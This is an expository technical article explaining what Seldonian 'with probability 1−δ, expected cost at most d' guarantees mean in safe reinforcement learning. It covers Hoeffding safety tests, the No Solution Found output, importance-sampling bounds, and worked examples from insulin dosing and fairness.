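# What "with probability 1−δ the policy is safe in expectation" means: the two layers of probability in high-confidence safe policy improvement

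## Two sources of chance: the training data and the episode

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions, either by trial and error or from records of decisions somebody else made. Researchers have tried using it to set insulin doses, control anaesthesia and choose advertisements for website visitors. A bad decision rule does harm in all of these, and in the medical cases it can kill a patient. Standard algorithms look for the rule with the best estimated results, but they don't guarantee how accurate the estimate is.

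*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm that lets the user choose a minimum level of performance and a small number δ. The algorithm is designed to return a policy that performs below that level with probability at most δ. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (*Science*, 2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues extended the idea to a wide class of user-defined measures of bad behaviour. They called algorithms with such a guarantee Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The usual guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a policy whose expected cost is at most d.

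Chance enters that sentence twice. "With probability" refers to the training data the algorithm happened to receive, and "expected" refers to what happens each time somebody runs the finished policy. A reader who confuses the two can easily mistake 1 − δ for the share of runs that go well.

### Policies, episodes and costs

A policy, written θ, is a rule that chooses an action in each situation, possibly at random. In the reinforcement-learning experiment of the 2019 paper the policy is a bolus calculator, which works out how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal. An episode is one run of a policy from start to finish, and in that experiment it lasts a day. (The researchers used a simulator of human metabolism and warned that nobody should carry the results straight into clinical practice.)

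The same calculator produces both good and bad days. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) attribute this variation to the state in which an episode begins and the random disturbances during it. If the policy chooses its actions randomly, those choices are a third source. A single day is therefore not enough to determine a policy's cost.

What one can define is an average. Let H stand for the history of an episode, meaning everything that happened in it, and let c(H) be the harm in that history as a number. The expected cost is

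J(θ) = E[ c(H) ], where H comes from running θ.

The E is the average over all the episodes that θ could produce, weighted by their probability. Thomas and colleagues point out that c can be very simple. The user labels a history 1 if something undesirable happened in it and 0 otherwise, and need not know which policies cause the undesirable behavior. J(θ) is then the probability that something undesirable happens in an episode.

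The threshold d is the largest expected cost that the user accepts, so a policy is safe if J(θ) ≤ d. Papers often write this condition as g(θ) ≤ 0, with g(θ) = J(θ) − d. The user may choose d directly or take it from the baseline policy, the one already in use. In the insulin experiment, d came from the baseline, so a new calculator counted as safe if it did not increase the prevalence of low blood sugar compared with the old one. Safe policy improvement is the task of beating a baseline with high probability, using a fixed data set. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still poses the problem in those terms. If there is too little evidence for a new policy, the algorithm returns No Solution Found and the baseline stays in use.

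The evidence is the training data, D. D is the entire recorded data set, such as several months of daily histories under the old calculator, not a single record.

The meaning of "safe" changed between the two papers. In 2015 Thomas and colleagues called a policy safe if they could vouch for it with confidence 1 − δ, and they noted that this described their belief about the policy rather than the policy itself. In the 2019 paper, a policy is safe exactly when g(θ) ≤ 0, whether or not anyone knows it. The later usage makes the two kinds of chance easy to separate, so this report uses it from here on.

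### What 299 clean episodes show

We cannot determine J(θ) by inspecting a policy, so we estimate it from episodes using a confidence bound.

Suppose an episode has cost 1 if it ends in catastrophe and cost 0 otherwise. The user sets d = 0.01, accepting at most one catastrophe per hundred episodes on average, and sets δ = 0.05. A single fixed policy runs for 299 independent episodes, and none of them ends in catastrophe.

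This does not prove that the policy never fails. A policy with a failure rate of exactly 1% gets through one episode with probability 0.99 and through 299 in a row with probability 0.99^299, which is about 0.0495. A policy with a higher failure rate has an even smaller chance of such a record. So if the true rate were above 1%, the tester would have seen something that happens less than 5% of the time, and on that ground one may state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. (With 298 clean episodes the figure is 0.05004, which just misses.)

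The 95% describes the reliability of the testing method. Suppose a tester approves a policy only if all 299 of 299 test episodes are free of failures. If a policy fails in at least 1% of episodes, the tester will approve it by mistake less than 5% of the time. The policy's failure rate is fixed, and chance affects only the recorded outcomes. Turning the 95% into a degree of belief about a particular policy requires further assumptions.

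The general formula follows from the same reasoning. If m independent episodes pass without a failure, find the rate u at which so clean a record would have probability exactly δ. That means solving (1 − u)^m = δ, which gives

u = 1 − δ^(1/m).

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derived this bound for small medical trials and also used it to calculate how many patients a trial needs. In their example, the cancer drug cisplatin causes irreversible hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients receive an additional protective treatment and none loses hearing, we can say with 90% confidence that the rate under the treatment is below 31%. For the running example, the same calculation is ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07, which rounds up to 299.

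At 95% confidence the bound is about 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small u, the logarithm of 1 − u is about −u. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. They credited it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, although medical writers had discussed it as early as 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The approximation is good even for small samples. With 20 patients it gives 15%, and the exact bound is 14%. Eypasch and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder, none of which had reported a major blood-vessel injury that cost a patient life or limb. Depending on the series,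 the data were compatible with a rate of up to 4 in 1,000 or up to 12 in 100, because the smaller series provided very little evidence.

Lowering d takes far more data than lowering δ. With d fixed at 0.01, cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the number of clean episodes needed from 299 to 688. With δ fixed at 0.05, cutting d from 0.01 to 0.001 raises it from 299 to 2,995. This is because δ enters the formula through a logarithm, whereas a tenfold lower failure rate takes about ten times the data. No number of clean episodes brings δ down to zero, since 0.99^m is always positive. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a website where the Seldonian researchers explain their work to a wider public, gives the practical consequence that an algorithm that had to be certain before it changed anything would never change anything.

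### The promise as a formula

The test with 299 episodes used data only to evaluate an existing policy. A learning algorithm uses data to produce the policy, which introduces the second kind of chance.

The algorithm is a function, a, that takes a data set D and returns a policy, a(D). If the patient had eaten differently last month, D would have been different, and the algorithm might have returned a different calculator. So D is random, and therefore so is a(D). If the algorithm uses random numbers, Thomas and colleagues count them as part of D.

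With the expected cost written out in full, the promise is

Pr_D( E_H[ c(H) | H from running a(D) ] ≤ d ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For a fixed data set D, a(D) is one definite policy, and only H, a future episode, is random. The expectation E_H averages over all such episodes and gives the policy's expected cost, a fixed number that is either at most d or above it. When D varies, the expected cost meets this bound for some data sets and exceeds it for others, and Pr_D is the total probability of the data sets for which it meets the bound. The algorithm's designer must ensure that this probability is at least 1 − δ. The user fixes d and δ in advance, so neither is random.

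δ is a data-level probability, taken over D, and J is an average over the episode-level probability, taken over H.

The supplement to the 2019 paper contains the same nesting as equation S21:

Pr( E_D′[ ĝ₁(a(D), D′) ] ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D′ is a second data set drawn independently from the same source as D, and ĝ₁ is an unbiased estimate of g. Thomas and colleagues add that the expectation is over D′ only, with D held fixed. They wrote the equation while discussing regression, where predictions do not affect the data, so old and new data can come from the same source. A policy affects what happens next, so the new episode must come from the new policy even though the training data came from an old one. This mismatch causes much of the technical difficulty in the field.

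Chance-constrained optimisation, a method from operations research that dates to the 1950s, uses a very similar-looking formula with a different meaning. It requires Pr( g(θ, W) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ for a fixed θ, where W is the situation the system will meet. A robot controller satisfies this if it avoids harming anyone in at least a share 1 − δ of the situations it might face. Here δ limits the share of bad situations for one controller, whereas the Seldonian δ limits the share of bad training sets, so a figure of 5% does not carry over from one formula to the other.

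The algorithm's choice of policy is random because it depends on the data D. A particular policy θ is either safe or not, so the probability that it is safe is 0 or 1. For this reason, Thomas and colleagues considered and rejected a definition that leaves out the data and requires only that the chosen policy be safe with probability 1 − δ. A Seldonian guarantee therefore restricts which algorithms are acceptable and does not restrict the set of acceptable policies.

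They compare their guarantee to those of "probably approximately correct" learning, where "probably" also refers to the draw of the training set. In their tumour example, a classifier is acceptable only if the probability that it calls a malignant tumour benign is at most 0.1%. That limit applies to errors across patients, while δ limits the probability of drawing a training set that produces an unacceptable classifier. A hospital could require an error rate of at most 0.1% with δ = 0.05, or allow an error rate of up to 5% but require δ = 0.001.

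### Drawing the data set again and again

The supplement explains 1 − δ with a thought experiment. If we drew many complete training sets from the same source and ran the algorithm on each, we would expect at most roughly 100δ% of the resulting models to behave undesirably.

Researchers can repeat the draw of training data many times when they have a simulator or a large pool of records to sample from. Thomas and colleagues used the records of 43,303 Brazilian students to train classifiers under five definitions of fairness. They ran 250 trials for each size of training set. In each trial they drew a new training set, then measured the fairness of the resulting classifier on a larger separate sample. With δ = 0.05, their algorithms produced an unfair classifier in under 5% of trials, while each of the other methods exceeded that limit in some settings. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025)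 reports a similar experiment on synthetic data. Over more than 2,000 repetitions, its method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time.

In the insulin simulation, none of the 200 trials produced a calculator that increased low blood sugar. The rule of three applies here too, with data sets in place of episodes. Zero bad outcomes in 200 trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an algorithm that returns an unsafe policy up to 1.5% of the time. That is well below δ = 0.05, but only for that simulated setting, and a Seldonian guarantee is supposed to hold for any source of data. Experiments can reveal that an algorithm breaks the guarantee, but it takes a proof to establish that the guarantee holds for every source.

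A real user has one data set and gets one policy, but it helps to imagine many draws. Suppose 1,000 teams each collect a data set from the same source and run the same algorithm with d = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, and every run returns a policy. A policy is unsafe if its failure rate is above 1%. On average, up to 50 teams will get an unsafe policy, though an unlucky set of draws might produce 60. The guarantee doesn't limit how unsafe those policies are, so their failure rates could be 1.1% or 40%, and a team can't tell from the guarantee whether its policy is one of them. The other 950 teams have safe policies, each of which may still fail in up to 1% of its episodes. If each of those teams runs its policy 1,000 times, they may see about 9,500 catastrophes in total, even though the guarantee held for every one of them.

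## The held-out safety test, step by step

The guarantee has to hold for every source of data, including sources the algorithm's designer knows nothing about. Thomas and colleagues achieve this by using one part of the data to propose a policy and the other part for a final test of it. The proof that this works is short, and a small extension of it limits how far over the threshold an approved policy is likely to be.

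### A search over algorithms

A machine-learning project usually starts with a measure of quality, f, and an algorithm that looks for the θ with the highest f(θ). Thomas and colleagues start one step earlier, with a designer who is looking for a good algorithm:

maximise f(a) over algorithms a, subject to Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here f(a) measures the quality of what the algorithm tends to return, and g is the expected cost minus the threshold, as before. The designer has to ensure that the algorithm satisfies the constraint before seeing the data or knowing which kind of harm the user will want to limit, because the user supplies g and δ later. Finding the best such algorithm is generally intractable, so Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm Seldonian if it satisfies the constraint, even if its f is low.

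A more common way to discourage harm is to subtract a penalty of λ times the amount of harm from the objective. The right λ depends on facts about the problem that the user rarely has. The threshold d is easier to choose because it is in units the user understands, such as days with low blood sugar. The harm can be almost anything measurable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), for example, applies the framework to harmful replies from language models.

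If the user sets several limits, each has its own δ and its own guarantee. With two limits at δ = 0.05 each, up to 10% of data sets could lead to a policy that breaks at least one of them. A user who needs a guarantee that both hold at once has to write them as a single constraint.

### From the data to a returned policy

The algorithm first divides D into two parts, D₁ and D₂, which the UMass tutorial *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* calls the candidate data and the safety data.

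The algorithm uses D₁ to pick one candidate policy. Because the policy with the best estimated quality might have little chance of passing the test, the algorithm also predicts the test result for each policy it considers. It takes the policy's average cost on D₁ and adds the safety margin that the test will add for a data set the size of D₂. If the total is at most d, it predicts that the policy will pass. It then chooses the policy with the best estimated quality among those predicted to pass, or the one closest to passing if there are none.

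These forecasts tend to be too optimistic, because the policy that scores best on D₁ usually does so partly by luck. In one version of the algorithm, Thomas and colleagues double the margin in the forecast, because optimistic forecasts would often select candidates that then fail the safety test.

The safety test uses only D₂. Suppose D₂ gives m independent estimates of the candidate's cost, Z₁ to Z_m, all within a known range of width b, and each correct on average. (A predictor of exam results can be run on old records, so its errors there provide the estimates directly. A policy is harder, because the recorded episodes came from a different policy and need reweighting first.) Write Z̄ for the average of the estimates. The test computes the upper bound

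U = Z̄ + b·√( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

and returns the candidate if U ≤ d. Otherwise the algorithm returns No Solution Found.

For example, take 1,000 records with costs between 0 and 1, a threshold of d = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Thomas and colleagues put 20% of the data in D₁ and 80% in D₂, so the test has 800 records and the margin is 0.043. A candidate passes if its average cost on those records is at most 0.1 − 0.043 = 0.057. The guarantee requires this margin, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of test records.

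### Hoeffding's bound and the proof

The margin comes from an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. It limits the chance that an average of independent, bounded measurements falls far below its true mean. If J is the true mean and t is any positive distance, then

Pr( Z̄ ≤ J − t ) ≤ exp( −2mt² / b² ).

For any positive λ, the quantity exp(λ·Σ(J − Zᵢ)) is at least exp(λmt) whenever Z̄ is at most J − t. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean M reaches a level L with probability at most M/L. The probability that Z̄ is at most J − t is therefore at most the mean of exp(λ·Σ(J − Zᵢ)) divided by exp(λmt). Because the measurements are independent, this mean is a product of m factors, one for each measurement. Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most exp(λ²b²/8) when the measurement stays within a range of width b. The probability is therefore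 at most exp(mλ²b²/8 − λmt). This bound is smallest at λ = 4t/b², where it equals exp(−2mt²/b²).

Setting this expression equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin in the safety test. From here on, t stands for that margin.

The proof first treats D₁ as fixed, which also fixes the candidate θ. If J(θ) ≤ d, the candidate is safe, so either approving or rejecting it is allowed. If J(θ) > d, the algorithm makes a mistake only if the candidate passes, which requires Z̄ + t ≤ d. Then Z̄ ≤ d − t < J(θ) − t, so the average Z̄ is more than t below its true mean J(θ). By Hoeffding's inequality, this happens with probability at most δ. Because this bound holds for every D₁, it also holds on average over D₁, so the algorithm returns an unsafe policy with probability at most δ over the draw of the data set.

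The proof's only assumption about how the algorithm chose the candidate is that it didn't use D₂. A poor selection method will make the algorithm return No Solution Found too often, but it can't break the guarantee. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a solution trained by someone else's algorithm. The safety test can still accept or reject such a solution, as long as its training didn't use the safety data. UMass' *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, a software package for building Seldonian algorithms, lists machine-checked proofs of the guarantees among the follow-up work.

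Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution within the range, so its margin is wide. In the catastrophe example with d = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, 299 episodes without a catastrophe were enough for the exact bound. Hoeffding's margin only falls to 0.01 with 14,979 episodes, so the test needs about fifty times as many even if no catastrophe occurs.

### Why the candidate needs fresh data

Suppose a team has 20 policies, each of which ends in catastrophe in just over 1% of episodes. It runs each policy for 299 episodes and adopts any that finishes without a failure. Each policy has just under a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 64%. The team would then report 95% confidence in a policy that passed by luck. If the team ran that policy for another 299 episodes, the chance of a second clean record would again be under 5%. D₂ serves the same purpose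 as those new episodes.

The same problem undermines a natural alternative to the Seldonian formulation, which lets the algorithm return any policy that the data support with confidence 1 − δ. With N policies to choose from, the probability of returning an unsafe one can be as high as min(1, Nδ), as Thomas and colleagues point out. Hoeffding's inequality also doesn't apply to the training data used to choose a policy, because the choice depended on all of those records together.

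The safety data D₂ can validly test only one candidate. If that candidate fails and a team adjusts it and tests it again on D₂, the adjusted candidate depends on D₂, so the proof no longer applies to it.

How to divide the data is a matter of judgement, because more candidate data lead to better candidates and more safety data lead to a smaller margin. The UMass tutorial *Safety Test* uses 40% of the data to choose the candidate and 60% for the safety test. It calls this split arbitrary and the best split an open question. Moving from 80% to 60% safety data widens Hoeffding's margin by about 15%.

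If there are only a few policies to choose from, the algorithm can skip the split and test all N of them on the whole data set, with an error limit of δ/N for each test. By the union bound, the chance that any of the N bounds is wrong is then at most δ, so the algorithm may return any policy that passes. For 27 policies and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin needs 2.1 times as much data to reach the same width as a single test on the whole data set. A 20/80 split needs only 1.25 times as much, but it tests one candidate instead of all 27. The union bound doesn't work when the policy has continuous settings, such as the weights of a neural network, because there are infinitely many policies.

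*SNPL* (2025) instead uses the entire data set both to choose a policy and to certify it. It relies on algorithmic stability, which means, roughly, that changing one record barely changes the choice, so the chosen policy can't depend much on the luck of particular records. The paper tests the method on a real problem, personalising the delivery of text messages.

### No Solution Found

In the proof, rejecting a candidate counts as a success. Thomas and colleagues ensure this by adding No Solution Found (NSF) to the set of possible outputs and setting g(NSF) ≤ 0. Without the NSF option, an algorithm with ten records would have to return some policy, and no method could guarantee that the policy was safe.

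The definition makes sense if something acceptable is already in place. When d is the baseline's own expected cost, keeping the baseline cannot increase the harm. But suppose the user sets d to an absolute 1%, and the existing calculator causes dangerous lows on 3% of days. No Solution Found leaves that calculator running, and the guarantee still counts the outcome as safe. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of the *Science* paper, acknowledges that the framework suits problems where returning no solution is permissible. The framework may not work for applications that need a new decision rule whatever the data show.

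Under this definition, an algorithm that always returns No Solution Found is Seldonian for any δ, including zero. The guarantee therefore doesn't show that an algorithm is useful, and the designer has to choose an f that gives a low score to an algorithm that never returns a new policy. The definition also makes δ a limit on the share of all data sets that lead to an unsafe policy. Because that total includes data sets that lead to no new policy, more than δ of the policies actually returned can be unsafe.

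A user can also set requirements that can't all be met. For example, some definitions of fairness contradict each other, and if the user requires two that do, the algorithm should return No Solution Found with high probability. It gives the same answer when there is too little data, so the user can't tell which reason applies. Thomas and colleagues list explaining the result to the user as future work.

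### How far over the threshold an approved policy can be

The guarantee alone does not limit the size of a violation. An algorithm that ignored its data, returned a reckless policy one time in twenty and returned No Solution Found otherwise would still be Seldonian with δ = 0.05. The safety test gives more protection against large violations, and we can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how much more.

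Take a fixed candidate whose true expected cost is above d by s margins, so that J(θ) = d + s·t. To pass, it needs an average of at most d − t on the safety data, which is (1 + s)·t below its true mean. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of that is at most exp(−2m(1 + s)²t²/b²). Since exp(−2mt²/b²) is δ by the choice of t, this is

δ^((1+s)²).

At s = 1 the chance is at most δ⁴, or about 6 in a million for δ = 0.05. The table lists other values for the example with 800 safety records, a threshold of 0.1 and a margin of 0.043.

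| True expected cost | Margins above d | Largest chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| just over 0.100 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.122 | ½ | about 0.12% |
| 0.143 | 1 | about 6 in a million |
| 0.187 | 2 | about 2 in a trillion |

These limits also hold for the whole algorithm, because they apply to whichever candidate D₁ produces. Over repeated draws of the data, the algorithm returns a policy that is one margin or more above the threshold at most 6 times in a million. An unsafe policy that passes the test is therefore much more likely to be slightly over the threshold than far over it, unless candidate selection hardly ever proposes one that is slightly over.

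If costs cannot be negative, the average Z̄ is at least 0, so a policy can pass only when the margin is d or smaller. Whenever passing is possible, a policy whose expected cost is 2d or more is therefore at least one margin over the threshold, and its chance of passing is at most δ⁴. The test with 299 clean episodes is less strict because it uses much less data. A policy with a 2% catastrophe rate passes it with probability 0.98^299, or about 0.24%. A policy with a 40% catastrophe rate has no realistic chance of passing either test.

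All of this assumes that the records are independent, the range b is correct and the future resembles the data. It also assumes a bound that holds exactly, such as Hoeffding's. Many implementations instead use Student's t-test, which treats the average as if it followed a bell curve. An approximation that works tolerably at 5% can be wrong by a large factor at 6 in a million.

### Hiring and student grades

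Implementers use the t-test because it needs far less data. Thomas and colleagues compared the two bounds on an artificial hiring problem, in which a program predicts applicants' aptitude from résumé quality. Ordinary linear regression overrates one group and underrates the other, by 0.67 points in total on a scale from −3 to 3, and more data would not shrink this gap. The user wanted a gap of at most 0.1, with δ = 0.05. In 200 trials, the version with Hoeffding's bound never returned a predictor that broke this limit, but it needed about 300,000 applicants to return a predictor more than half the time. The t-test version needed about 10,000, and its error rate also stayed below δ.

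They then used the t-test version on the Brazilian student records to predict grade averages from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods overrated men relative to women by 0.27 or 0.28 grade points on a four-point scale. With a limit of 0.05, three variants of the Seldonian algorithm had gaps between 0.01 and 0.03 and returned a predictor every time, though their predictions were slightly less accurate overall. A penalty method reduced the gap to 0.04 with λ = 1, but the gap was 0.26 with λ = 0.1, and a user would not know in advance which value to pick.

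The experiment is weaker evidence about δ than its size suggests. The researchers trained each method 43,303 times, leaving out a different student each time. Any two training sets therefore differed by a single student, so all the runs together are close to one draw of D. The classification experiment on the same records is a much better check because it used 250 fresh training sets at each size.

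### One virtual patient, 27 alternatives

For the insulin experiment Thomas and colleagues used the union bound and the t-test, with no split. The patient was "adult#003" in a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials in early testing. The calculator computes a dose before each meal as

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates / CR,

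where CF and CR are settings that a physician has to tune for each person. The physician in the experiment proposed ranges, 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF, and the baseline policy drew a new pair at random from them each day. This variation is essential, because a record of a single pair would give the algorithm no way to evaluate any other. The ranges included dangerous settings. With CR near 8.5 the patient often had low blood sugar.

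The algorithm could choose among 27 alternatives, each covering a quarter of the physician's range. The safety test used an expected penalty for low blood sugar, which grew with the square of the shortfall below 108 mg/dL. The threshold was the baseline's expected penalty, and δ was 0.05. The algorithm estimated each alternative's penalty by, in effect, averaging the days on which the random settings fell within its quarter, so a month of data gave only seven or eight days for each.

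It then computed 28 bounds, one for each alternative and one for the baseline, each with an error limit of 0.05/28, or about 0.18%. An alternative passed if the upper bound on its cost was no higher than the lower bound on the baseline's. The algorithm returned the passing alternative with the best estimated overall blood sugar control. The comparison algorithm used the same estimates but skipped the safety test and always returned the alternative that had the best estimate.

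With little data, the comparison algorithm often returned a policy that increased low blood sugar, and its failure rate fell to 5% only after roughly 75 days of data. The Seldonian algorithm had no such failures in 200 trials, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 1.5%. It returned its first new policies with about a month of data, returned them frequently from around 75 days, and always returned one with five months. The safety requirement therefore required little extra data here, since the Seldonian algorithm began to make changes regularly at about the time when changes became reasonably safe without a test.

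The researchers gave the Seldonian algorithm an approximate model of the patient, which reduced the noise in the estimates. Without the model, some of the returned policies made low blood sugar more common, though in well under 5% of trials.

The guarantee was for this one patient. Clinical studies of new calculators often show an average improvement across a group, but some members may still get worse. In this experiment, δ is a probability over the days of data that one person might have produced. Thomas and colleagues repeated the test on all ten virtual adults in the simulator, with four definitions of harm, and reported failure rates well below 5% in every case. But they ran only 32 trials for each combination, and even 32 successes out of 32 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 8.9%. No single combination had enough trials to confirm that δ = 0.05 held, although together they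 make a failure rate far above 5% unlikely.

Under one of the four definitions, the algorithm returned No Solution Found in every trial. The original constraint covered only low blood sugar, and the new policies often increased the time that adult#003 spent with high blood sugar. This definition constrained time with high blood sugar instead, and all 27 alternatives either broke that constraint or worsened overall control.

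## Bounding a new policy's average from another policy's data

In the insulin experiment, the algorithm evaluated each of the 27 alternative calculators without running it, using the days on which the old calculator happened to draw settings that the alternative could also have drawn. An alternative that covers a quarter of the physician's range draws settings in that quarter four times as often as the old calculator did. A recorded day with such settings therefore gets a weight of four in the estimate, and any other day gets a weight of zero.

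The factor of four is an importance weight. Statisticians call the general method importance sampling, and estimating one policy's average from another policy's data is off-policy evaluation. High-confidence off-policy evaluation adds a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, which the safety test requires.

### The importance-sampling identity

Write β for the behaviour policy, the one that produced the records. The expected cost of the new policy θ is a sum over all possible histories h, and multiplying and dividing each term by Pr(h | β) doesn't change it:

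J(θ) = Σ Pr(h | θ) c(h) = Σ Pr(h | β) · [ Pr(h | θ) / Pr(h | β) ] · c(h) = E[ w(H) c(H) ], where H comes from running β and w(H) is the ratio in brackets, evaluated at H.

The ratio in square brackets is the importance weight w(h). It looks impossible to compute, because the probability of a history depends on how the patient's body or the website's visitors respond, and nobody knows those probabilities. But the world responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it. Those factors appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel and leave only the policies' own action probabilities:

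w(h) = [θ's probability of action 1 / β's probability of action 1] × [the same ratio for action 2] × … × [the same ratio for the last action].

The user needs to know how likely the old policy was to take each recorded action, but doesn't need a model of the patient.

Both kinds of chance are in this identity. The left side is an average over the episodes that θ would produce if somebody ran it. The right side is an average over episodes of β, and the training data contain m of those. Each recorded episode gives one estimate, Zᵢ = w(Hᵢ) c(Hᵢ), which is correct on average. A bound U computed from Z₁ to Z_m then satisfies

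Pr_D( J(θ) ≤ U ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The δ covers only the luck of the old policy's records, since J(θ) doesn't depend on them.

### Why the weights explode in long episodes

Suppose the old policy picks uniformly at random among four actions and the new policy always takes one particular action in each situation. After one step, the weight is 4 if the recorded action matches the new policy's and 0 if it doesn't. After ten steps, about one episode in a million matches at every step and has weight 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576, while the rest have weight 0. The expected weight is still 1, but in a sample of 10,000 episodes, all the weights will most likely be 0.

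Hoeffding's bound from the safety test depends on the largest value an estimate could take, b. For a margin of t it needs

m = b² ln(1/δ) / (2t²)

records. If the ratio of action probabilities can reach r at each step, b can reach r^T in an episode of T steps, and the number of records grows with r^(2T).

*Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015), a doctoral thesis, includes a small example in which a program moves around a grid for up to 100 steps. Each episode's total reward is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. To estimate the average reward of a better policy, Thomas weighted the rewards from 500,000 episodes of an old policy that moved at random. The estimate was 0.900, which matched the true value to three decimal places. About 70% of the weighted rewards were close to zero and the largest was 68. But the largest possible weighted reward was about 9 × 10⁵⁹, so Hoeffding's margin would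 be more than 10⁵⁷, even though the true average can't exceed 1.

One improvement is to weight each reward only by the actions that came before it, since later actions cannot have affected it. This makes the estimate much less noisy, and in the grid example the weighted estimates lay between 0.8 and 1.6. But the theoretical range still runs to about 10⁵⁸, and Hoeffding's bound depends on that range rather than on the observed spread.

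### A rare dangerous action

The problem can occur even when each episode has only one action. Suppose the old policy takes a dangerous action with probability 0.001 and the new policy takes it with probability 0.1. The dangerous action has a cost of 1 and every other action has a cost of 0, so the true expected costs are 0.001 for the old policy and 0.1 for the new one.

A recorded episode with the dangerous action has weight 0.1 / 0.001 = 100, the ratio of the action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, so its weighted cost is 100. All other episodes have a weighted cost of 0. The expected weighted cost is correct, since 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. But the range b is now 100, so a Hoeffding margin of 0.05 at δ = 0.05 requires 100² × ln 20 / (2 × 0.05²), or about 6 million episodes. Running the new policy itself would give the same margin after 600 episodes, but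 it would take the dangerous action about 60 times.

Hoeffding's bound is wasteful here because it allows for a variable that is often 0 and often 100, whereas this one is almost always 0. The variance of the weighted cost is about 10, and Hoeffding's bound allows for up to 2,500. Maurer and Pontil published an inequality in 2009 that uses the variance measured in the data, known as an empirical Bernstein bound. Its margin is

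√( 2V ln(2/δ) / m ) + 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1)),

where V is the sample variance. The range b still appears, but the second term shrinks in proportion to m and not merely to its square root. If the sample variance is close to the true one, about 59,000 records give a margin of 0.05 in the example, a hundredth of what Hoeffding's bound needs.

### Cutting off the largest values

For long episodes, even b divided by m is far too large. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) removes b from the bound. It uses rewards, where higher is better, and gives a lower bound on the new policy's average reward. The method replaces each weighted reward X with Y = min(X, c), where c is a cut-off. Lowering some values can only lower the average, so for any c, a lower bound on the average of Y is also a lower bound on the average of X. Since Y lies between 0 and c,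 the empirical Bernstein bound applies to it with c in place of b.

A high cut-off c leaves a wide range, while a low one throws away much of the reward. The best value depends on the data, but the proof requires c to be chosen without looking at the records used to compute the bound. Thomas and colleagues therefore used a twentieth of the records to choose c and computed the bound on the rest. An earlier method by Bottou and colleagues (2013) discarded episodes above a cut-off taken from the same records it used for the bound, which is why Thomas classed it as approximate.

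The cut-off works for lower bounds but not for upper bounds on cost. If it is applied to the weighted costs in the rare-action example with c = 10, each dangerous episode counts as 10 instead of 100, and the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01. An upper bound on this smaller average is not an upper bound on the true cost. With a threshold of d = 0.05 and a few hundred thousand records, the policy would pass the safety test almost every time although its expected cost is twice the threshold, and more data would make this error more likely.

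The remedy is to measure safety instead of harm by defining the reward of an episode as 1 − c(H). The average reward is then 1 − J(θ), and subtracting a lower bound on it from 1 gives a valid upper bound on the cost. In the example, a safe episode has weight 0.9/0.999 and reward 1, so its weighted reward is about 0.901. A dangerous episode has weight 100 but reward 0, so its weighted reward is 0. With a cut-off of 1, the weighted rewards have a range of 1, and even Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of 0.05 with 600 records.

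More likely than not, those 600 records contain no dangerous action. The bound is then 1 − 0.901 + 0.05, or about 0.15, which is still above the true cost of 0.1. It holds because the user knows that the new policy takes the rare action 10% of the time, and the calculation assigns nearly the maximum cost to episodes that the records don't cover. As a result, the bound is nearly as high when the rare action is harmless. With a cut-off of 1, no amount of data can bring the bound below about 0.099, so a policy that takes a harmless but unfamiliar action 10% of the time would never pass a threshold of 0.05. A higher cut-off would let it pass, but only with more records.

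Thomas advises flipping the cost before weighting it. Flipping the weighted cost Z instead, to 100 − Z, gives nearly every record the value 100, so a cut-off below 100 lowers almost all of them.

The same asymmetry appears when the old policy never takes an action that the new one might take. The weighted average then leaves that action out, because the data contain no record of it. Thomas and colleagues prove that the estimated reward is then too low on average, so a lower bound on reward remains valid. A weighted estimate of cost would also be too low, which would make the new policy look safer than it is.

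### What the 2015 experiments found

Thomas and colleagues compared four bounds using the mountain car problem, a standard test in which a program has to get an underpowered car up a hill. They used 100,000 episodes of up to 20 steps, with total rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The average weighted reward was 0.191. The largest observed was about 316, though values above a billion were possible.

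| Method | 95% lower bound on the average reward |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein, no cut-off | −129,703 |
| Anderson's inequality | 0.055 |
| Cut-off plus empirical Bernstein | 0.154 |

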